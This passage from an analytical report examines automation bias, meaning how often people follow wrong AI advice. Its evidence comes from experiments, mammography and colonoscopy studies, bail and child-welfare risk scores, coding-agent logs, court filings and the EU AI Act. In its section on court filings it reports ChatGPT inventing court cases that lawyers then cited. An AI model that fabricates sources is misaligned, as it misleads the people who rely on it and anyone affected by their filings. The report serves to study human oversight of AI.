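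That explains most of the gap, but not all. To reach 80%, 26 of the 46 people (57%) would have to switch. Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask the AI, had not yet committed to an answer, and received a reason for an answer that was already tempting. In many of Berger's datasets, people had given their own answer before they saw the AI's. To predict how people will treat an AI's errors, a policymaker should therefore ask which of these situations is closer to the one they are considering.

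The adoption rate and the accuracy figures also don't match exactly. When the AI was wrong, people had the right answer on their own in about 13 of 23 cases, or 57%. If they had given up 20% of those answers, accuracy would have fallen by 11 points, about twice the 5.3 in the table. Part of the difference may come from the heavy weight of the rearrest cases. The 20% may also be too high:

- In three datasets, people judged the same cases again in a separate session, so some switches may have been ordinary changes of mind.
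- In four others, different people worked with and without AI. Berger and colleagues inferred adoption from the difference between the groups and set it to zero whenever people moved away from the AI's answer, which tends to raise the average.

Wrong advice probably lowers performance by 5 to 11 points in these datasets. The upper end is close to the 11-point drop among clinicians in Jabbour's study.

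### Independent judgments with a tie-breaker

The tie-breaker method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 points (3.7 to 5.3). It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers. The gain ranged from about 2 points for the most accurate people to 8 points for the least accurate.

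It works because the second person sides with the AI more often when the AI is right. Tie-breakers chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time, while people who received it as advice adopted it only 34% of the time. In the example with 90% and 70% accuracy, and with independent errors, the method would get 87 of 100 cases right:

(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.868

The terms are the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, those in which only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the person, and those in which only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI. The advised person in that example got 84 of the 100 cases right. The tie-breaker has to give a second opinion on 34 of the 100 cases. In Berger's data, that share was 22 to 49%, depending on the task.

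But when the AI was wrong, the method was 17 percentage points less accurate than a single person working alone, because the tie-breaker often made the same mistake as the AI. When the first person was right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw it as advice. The method suits a hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses overall, though it would be a poor choice where the human is there mainly to catch rare but disastrous AI errors.

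## How the experiments differ from use at work

How often people follow automated advice in a laboratory predicts how often they will follow it in a hospital or an office only if the same conditions hold there, and often they don't. Some of the differences probably make the experiments overstate overreliance, and others make them understate it.

### How often the machine is wrong

In several of the best-known experiments, half of the advice was wrong. If people followed wrong advice 80% of the time, they would accept 40 errors per 100 decisions at that error rate (50 × 0.8), but 2.4 if the AI were wrong in 3% of cases (3 × 0.8).

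Few workplaces would knowingly keep an aid that is wrong half the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research in which aids less than roughly 70 to 75% reliable could leave people worse off than having no aid.

But the figure of 2.4 holds only if people check just as carefully when errors are rare, and research on rare targets gives reason to doubt that they do. Cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of the mammograms that radiologists search, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, and people searching for something rare miss a large share of it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one of its studies, when only 10% of the items were targets, the average person missed 51.1% of the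 targets. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

An AI's errors are rare, so people who check its work may miss them as they miss other rare targets. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives two reasons why people miss rare targets: they stop searching sooner, and they become less willing to report a find. In its experiments, strong warnings about the detection software's failings reduced missed cancers when cancers were common, but not when they were rare. A warning that works in an experiment with many AI errors may therefore do little at work. This is an inference, because the results concern rare cancers, not rare software errors.

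*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) note the paradox that people trust a machine more when it is more accurate, which makes them less likely to question its output.

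The laboratory evidence for this is mixed. Students in Manzey's experiment were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Students in Skitka's experiment often missed events that their aid failed to flag, even though they underestimated its reliability.

However careless people become, they can't accept more errors than the machine makes. The table shows accepted errors per 100 decisions.

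| Follow rate for wrong advice | AI wrong in 50% of cases | AI wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 40 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 50 | 3 |

Less careful checking can add at most 0.6 errors per 100 decisions if the laboratory rate was 80%, but if it was 20%, the true number of errors could be up to five times the estimate. Low laboratory rates could therefore be the most misleading when errors are rare. The table also counts all errors equally, although in some settings a single error can be disastrous.

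### Who takes part, and in what task

Many participants in these experiments are students or online workers doing a task for the first time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) looked at whether this affects the results. Of the studies it collected on AI systems that explain their answers, nine found automation bias and four did not.

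Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, people with medical knowledge did something unlike their own work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. In another three, experts did a realistic version of their own work, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts and realistic tasks.

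The pattern is striking, but it rests on seven studies of experts doing realistic work. Ziadeh and Knoche also count and classify the studies inconsistently. The groups of five, two and three add up to ten studies, not nine, the list of nine includes one study twice, and they elsewhere cite another of the nine as having found little or no automation bias.

Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system on the experts it was meant for. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict uncertain outcomes, so the difference between their results and those of the other studies could come from the task rather than the people. Counting studies for and against also ignores their size, and some of the studies that found no automation bias may have been too small to detect it.

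The larger experiments fit the same pattern. Wrong advice reduced accuracy proportionally much less among Jabbour's clinicians than among members of the public who used chatbots. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to expertise. Still, figures from online workers probably overstate how often trained staff follow wrong advice in their own field.

Other features of real work probably make people follow wrong advice more often. In many experiments, the evidence against the advice is on the same screen, but at work it may be in another department's records, and someone with a queue of cases may not look for it. Romeo and Conti, citing earlier reviews, report that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is harder to verify and when they are overloaded.

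### Having to answer for mistakes

Pilots and doctors may have to explain an error to an employer or a court, but a student faces no consequences for missing a gauge in a simulator. If accountability makes people check more, experiments without it exaggerate automation bias.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested the effect of accountability on two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. As with the similar finding among airline pilots, this may only be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

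Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that link among the pilots only in a post hoc analysis, and the accountability they assigned had no significant effect. But professional pilots may have already felt responsible, so that assigning accountability added little. If so, the null result would not show that accountability is useless for students or new staff.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 undergraduates, who identified targets in a simulated combat task with a decision aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable. Each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the difference could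 have disappeared by chance.

Automation bias may also depend on which decisions people have to justify. The medical students in Lyell's study had to give a reason if they overrode an alert, but not if they followed it. An employer with the same rule makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing, which could increase automation bias.

### What changes with repeated use

Someone who uses an AI system every day may come to trust it more, learn its weaknesses or start ignoring it. Most experiments end too soon to show which. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of the trials (19%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lasted after the help stopped. Three-quarters took place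 in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. These counts are approximate, because an AI tool did the search and screening. Wang checked the data the tool extracted and corrected 36 entries on exposure alone.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could measure. In the table, Yₜ is the average result on case *t*, such as the share of people who get it right. The first digit in brackets shows whether people had the AI (1) or not (0) on all the earlier cases, and the second shows whether they had it on case *t*.

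| Effect | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τₜ) | Yₜ(1…1, 1) − Yₜ(0…0, 0) | Having the AI on every case with never having it |
| Immediate (δₜ) | Yₜ(0…0, 1) − Yₜ(0…0, 0) | Getting the AI for the first time with never having it |
| Habituation (Δₜ) | Yₜ(1…1, 1) − Yₜ(0…0, 1) | Having had the AI all along with getting it for the first time |
| Skilling (λₜ) | Yₜ(1…1, 0) − Yₜ(0…0, 0) | Losing the AI after constant use with never having had it |

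When a driver starts using a navigation app, the immediate effect is how much better she finds her way on the first day. The habituation effect is how much that benefit grows or shrinks over a year of daily use. The skilling effect is the change in her ability to find her way without the app. It is negative if, when her phone battery dies, she gets lost on roads she would once have known. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ), so a test on the first day can miss a later decline or improvement.

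A negative habituation effect could mean that people have started to follow the AI blindly or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Automation bias can also grow while the habituation effect is positive. If the AI is usually right, people who follow it more indiscriminately will get more cases right on average but also accept more of its errors.

### Why randomising case by case can mislead

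In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomised the AI's help case by case, so the same person had it for some decisions and not for others. This design is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison. But if reliance grows with use, people who have the AI for only some decisions will rely on it less than people who always have it.

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and people who can't see its answers agree with it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose also that agreement rises to 80% when people first see its answers, and to 90% after long, constant use. In a trial that shows the AI's answer in a random half of cases, people get half the exposure, so agreement on those cases would level off at about 85%.

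| | Without AI | Aided cases in the trial | AI on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the AI | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Right on all cases | 66% | 78% | 82% |
| Right when the AI is wrong | 30% | 15% | 10% |

The trial would put the benefit of the AI at 12 points (78 − 66), when giving it to people for every case would produce a benefit of 16 (82 − 66). Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the bias in a long trial gives the same gap:

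bias = −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β = −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04

Here p is the chance that a case comes with AI help, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises agreement beyond the immediate effect.

The trial would underestimate both the AI's usefulness and the harm from its wrong advice. When the AI is wrong, constant use lowers accuracy by 20 points, from 30% to 10%, but the trial would show a drop of only 15 points.

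If people rely on the AI less each time they see it make an error, the trial will overstate the benefit of an AI that is usually right. Wang and Baiocchi's models also assume that using the AI doesn't change people's skills. If it erodes them, people in the trial will be out of practice when they work unaided, which makes the AI's help look more valuable. These conclusions come from simplified models. Which change occurs at a given workplace may depend on whether people ever learn that the advice was wrong, since feedback strongly affected trust in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments.

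Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the AI, some never do, and the rest either gain or lose it at staggered times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it requires many decision-makers. In simulations where reliance grew as much as in the example, it needed more than about 830 to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. When reliance grew twice as much, it needed about 175. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

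### Scripted advice and older machines

In many of these experiments, the "AI" was a script in which the researchers had planted errors, or a model that newer ones have overtaken. This matters little for studying, say, whether people accept a wrong number that contradicts the table beside it, because their mistake doesn't depend on whether a researcher or a model produced the number. But such an experiment can't show how often a current model would make that error, or whether it would make different kinds of errors. For example, the model that Marcoccia and colleagues used failed on their film questions, but newer models often answered them correctly.

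As models improve, their remaining errors may be the hardest ones to spot. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If an older system made ten errors in 100 cases, eight of the first kind and two of the second, people would miss about 2.8 of the ten, or 28%, at those rates. If a newer system made only the two harder errors, the same people would miss about 1.4 of them, or 69%. The share of wrong advice that people followed would more than double while the number of errors they accepted fell by half, even though they checked just as carefully.

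Two earlier studies cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people rated a model as less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. Experiments in which the AI makes obvious mistakes may therefore make participants more suspicious than users of a current model would be, at least when that model fails mostly on hard tasks.

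An experiment with question-answering AI, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), produced much lower figures than the scripted experiments. Wrong advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had first been right, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. The 1.7% is a share of all the cases in which teams were first right, including those in which the advice was also right, so it understates how often they followed wrong advice. If the AI was wrong in one in twenty of those cases, the teams followed about a third of its wrong advice (1.7 ÷ 5). Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, and then failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. An AI that makes the same mistakes as its users can therefore do harm by confirming their wrong answers, and measures that count only switches to a wrong answer would not capture that harm.

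Most experiments also give people a single recommendation to accept or reject, the kind of help that Wang and Baiocchi's framework covers. They point out that large language models don't fit the framework, because these models produce long texts that depend on what the user asks and can adapt to the user over time. Unlike someone given a fixed recommendation, a person who doubts a chatbot's answer can question it, and the reply may be a correction or a more persuasive defence of the error.

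## Evidence from systems in use

Studies of systems in everyday use avoid many of the problems with laboratory experiments. But researchers often can't tell which advice was wrong or what the user would have decided alone, so they have trouble distinguishing overreliance from ordinary error.

### Older software in breast screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to assess. Its use spread quickly in the United States after Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002.

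Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (2007) describes a study published that year by Fenton, Taplin and Carney. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which used computer-aided detection (CAD). Cancer detection barely changed when facilities introduced the software, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Biopsies became more common, and overall accuracy was lower with CAD (0.871 against 0.919, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). More biopsies without clearly more cancers could mean that radiologists were following false marks, which would be commission errors. But only seven facilities used CAD, so other differences between facilities could have affected the result.

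*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) to 129,807 read without it. The table shows these results alongside those of a recent Swedish trial of AI. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of healthy women it clears.

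| Study | Sensitivity with software | Sensitivity without | Specificity with software | Specificity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, all 271 radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| Swedish trial | 80.5% | 73.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The Swedish sensitivities are lower partly because the trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening, while the American study stopped at one year.)

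The second row suggests that radiologists made omission errors on cancers the software had not marked. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study that found this for some kinds of visible lesion, but they warn that their own result comes from a subgroup. The result also rests on few cancers. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the mammograms that the 107 radiologists read without CAD included about 230 cancers, and the radiologists missed about 24. At their miss rate with CAD, they would have missed about 39. The patients may also have differed, because the radiologists worked with CAD at some sites and without it at others.

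The radiologists did not follow the software blindly. Lehman and colleagues estimate that CAD puts 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the mammograms of every 1,000 women. Radiologists raised false alarms for about 84 in every 1,000 healthy women with CAD and 86 without it, so they must have dismissed nearly all of those marks. They may have dismissed some correct marks too, and this underreliance could help explain why CAD brought no benefit.

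### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support, compared with 73.8% in standard screening, and false alarms were no more common.

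The gain in sensitivity makes the reduction in missed cancers look larger than it was. Sánchez gives the trial's detection rates, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Another 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. Sensitivity follows from these numbers:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% (73.8% before rounding)

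Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. That fall was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found with AI would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm.

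AI support clearly did not make this screening programme worse overall. But that doesn't show how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, because the share of cancers they find with AI has two parts:

cancers found = (cancers the AI flags × share the radiologists act on) + (cancers the AI misses × share the radiologists catch)

Suppose two hospitals use different AI systems, and radiologists at both act on 95% of the cancers that the AI flags.

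| | AI flags | Radiologists catch, of those the AI misses | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 70% of cancers | 47% | About 81% |
| Second hospital | 85% of cancers | None | About 81% |

Both hospitals match the Swedish result, but radiologists at the second no longer catch any of the AI's misses, so they would not make up for it if the AI got worse. The trial's overall figures therefore do not show whether radiologists overrely on the AI.

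### Mammograms that the AI called normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what happens when the AI misses a cancer. The study followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal". Radiologists could read each mammogram with or without the AI's software, and the study counted a mammogram as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software. After adjustment for who read the mammogram and how the AI had classified it, radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 per 1,000 without.

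The researchers also recorded what happened to the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal:

| Mammograms tagged normal | With AI support | Without AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman called back for more tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

With AI support, radiologists found 20 cancers in the mammograms the AI had tagged "normal". They would have found 36 at the rate for such mammograms read without AI support. They also spent a median of 16 seconds on each of these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI had left unclassified. Both results are what we would expect if radiologists relied too much on the "normal" tag.

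There are good reasons to doubt that explanation, however. The comparison involves only 45 cancers and is borderline statistically significant. Radiologists chose their software case by case and could see the tag before choosing. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a mammogram tagged "normal" may have switched to the other software, which would have moved any cancer in it into the group without AI support. Radiologists with AI support also sent just as many of these mammograms for discussion, which doesn't suggest that they were clearing them without a careful look.

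Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, another feature helped them find far more. When a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software showed a warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 52%, and only long-term follow-up can show whether those rejections were sound or a sign of underreliance.

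Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms, but the same deference would leave the AI's rare misses uncorrected.

### Colonoscopy after a period with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether regularly using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy when they work without it. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth or cancer.

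In colonoscopies without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6.0 percentage point drop was 1.6 to 10.5. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. Patients in the second period were also somewhat younger, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by whether patients were over or under 60.

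Another reason for caution is that the colonoscopies done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% recorded before the centres had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could have been a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for, but different patients or busier clinics could have had the same effect.

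The drop was also concentrated among the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate fell by 15.1 points. The rate among the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and the overall result is fragile because it depends so heavily on five people.

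If the decline is real, it would be deskilling rather than automation bias, because the AI was off and there was no advice to follow. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from gradually practising a task less. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

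A later Norwegian study did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
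|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, which is outside that range. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, so a short-lived effect could have faded, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this reassuring, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

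AI also had no measurable benefit for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to the software, which would be underreliance, but did not record which alerts the doctors ignored.

### A judge and a risk score

The best evidence from courts is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, first described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). When police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers showed the judge the scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases.

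In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The rates below come from their counts.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, but would have agreed in about 69.9% without seeing it. Seeing it therefore removed only about a fifth of the disagreements (5.6 of 30.1 percentage points).

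To find out whether this influence was good or bad, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after release on a signature. Random assignment makes it possible to get round this. The share of people wrongly given bail is

wrongly given bail = (would have behaved if released) − (released and behaved)

The first term is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because assignment was random. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, and they can observe the other terms. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

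The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly because they called for bail too often. The judge therefore had good reason, on average, to disagree with them. The trial shows neither overreliance nor underreliance overall, although good recommendations could have offset harm from bad ones and left the average unchanged. Wang and Baiocchi describe the trial as an experiment with a single judge, so it is weak evidence of how other judges would respond. They also note that the trial's test found no carry-over from one case to the next but may have been too weak to detect it. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

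### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study wrong advice that no experimenter had introduced. Since 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. They need a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. The county later discovered that the system had been calculating some of the score's inputs wrongly, often recording a zero instead of the correct value.

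De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the results with the scores staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. They had also changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply disregarding it.

This is some of the best evidence that people at work can resist an automated system's errors. The staff probably didn't know that the software was faulty, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. This gave them more independent evidence than a radiologist has when looking at the same image as the AI. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the formula should have produced, whether or not it was wrong about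 the child. The study shows that staff could partly tell good scores from bad ones, but not that they caught most of the bad ones or avoided relying on them too much.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people, not AI, had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. How readily people correct an error may therefore depend on its direction.

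### How developers supervise coding agents

*SWE-chat* (2026) studied logs of real sessions with coding agents, which write and run software for their users. Users interrupted Anthropic's Claude Code agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing, but they objected to its work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts.

These users were evidently active, but their frequent objections don't prove that they checked the agent's work carefully. People who left all the code to the agent, known as "vibe coding", objected about as often as other users, yet the resulting code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 when people worked alone. Users may object to a broken button but never notice a security hole. The logs also don't show how many of the agent's errors users accepted,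 so the objection rate can't be converted into a follow rate.

In Anthropic's own data from February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. Judging whether this is better or worse supervision would require knowing how often the steps they no longer approved were harmful.

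*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, suggests that approval can become a formality. Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to report approving code they didn't fully understand, which fits overreliance. One developer wanted to control what an agent could do "without having to supervise every action". The survey can't show that demanding supervision leads to careless approval, though, because people who struggle with a project may find both the code and the supervision harder.

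### Invented court citations

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions that deal with such filings.

Many of these filings are clear examples of automation bias, because a lawyer could have discovered the invented case by spending a few minutes looking it up. (The database also includes people representing themselves, who may not know how to check.) But the total doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out the errors they caught before filing. Suppose that 500 filings with invented citations reached the courts. Lawyers would have caught half of the faulty drafts if there were 1,000 to begin with, and 99.5% if there were 100,000.

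Even if we knew how many filings were prepared with AI, we could only estimate how often using AI ends in an invented citation. That depends both on how often the AI invents cases and on how often lawyers catch them. Calculating the follow rate requires the number of drafts that contained an invented citation, and nobody records the drafts that lawyers fix before filing. The database also omits invented citations that no judge or opponent noticed. The count could rise because lawyers are checking less, because more of them use AI, or because courts have become better at spotting invented citations.

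### A car crash on Autopilot

Accident investigations have the same problem in a more extreme form. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also criticised how the car monitored drivers' attention.

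The board had good evidence that he was not supervising the car. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and he neither braked nor steered away. He had also told his wife that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so he had reason to be wary there.

But he evidently dealt with the problem on those earlier trips, because he did not crash. If investigators had studied one of those trips, they might have described an attentive driver correcting a faulty system. They only investigate when the system has failed and the driver has not stepped in, so in crashes like this one the driver will nearly always appear to have relied too much on the system. This would be true even if drivers corrected 999 out of 1,000 such swerves.

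Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. In hindsight, the barrier and the earlier swerves stand out, but a driver on a familiar road has many other things to notice and usually arrives safely. The verdict of overreliance may well be right in this case, but people also play with their phones in cars without driver assistance. To know how much Autopilot contributed, investigators would have to compare how often drivers look away with and without it, which they can't do from a single crash.

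## What regulation and safety guidance assume

Lawmakers and safety bodies already rely on people to catch an AI's errors. Some of their texts mention automation bias by name, and each makes a testable claim about how people behave.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure (Annex III) and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "remain aware" that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much.

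Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or require providers to show that awareness of automation bias reduces errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the usual compliance tests are hard to apply to human oversight. An inspector can check whether a warning appears on the screen, but would need an experiment to find out whether it changes anyone's decisions.

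*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's recognition of human fallibility vague and points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Yet in several of the medical experiments, people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. A warning that made overseers reject more advice, both good and bad, would fit the wording of Article 14 but could lead to worse decisions.

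None of this applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amending law, on EUR-Lex, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

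Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never changes its design may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also changed the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee a particular level of literacy.

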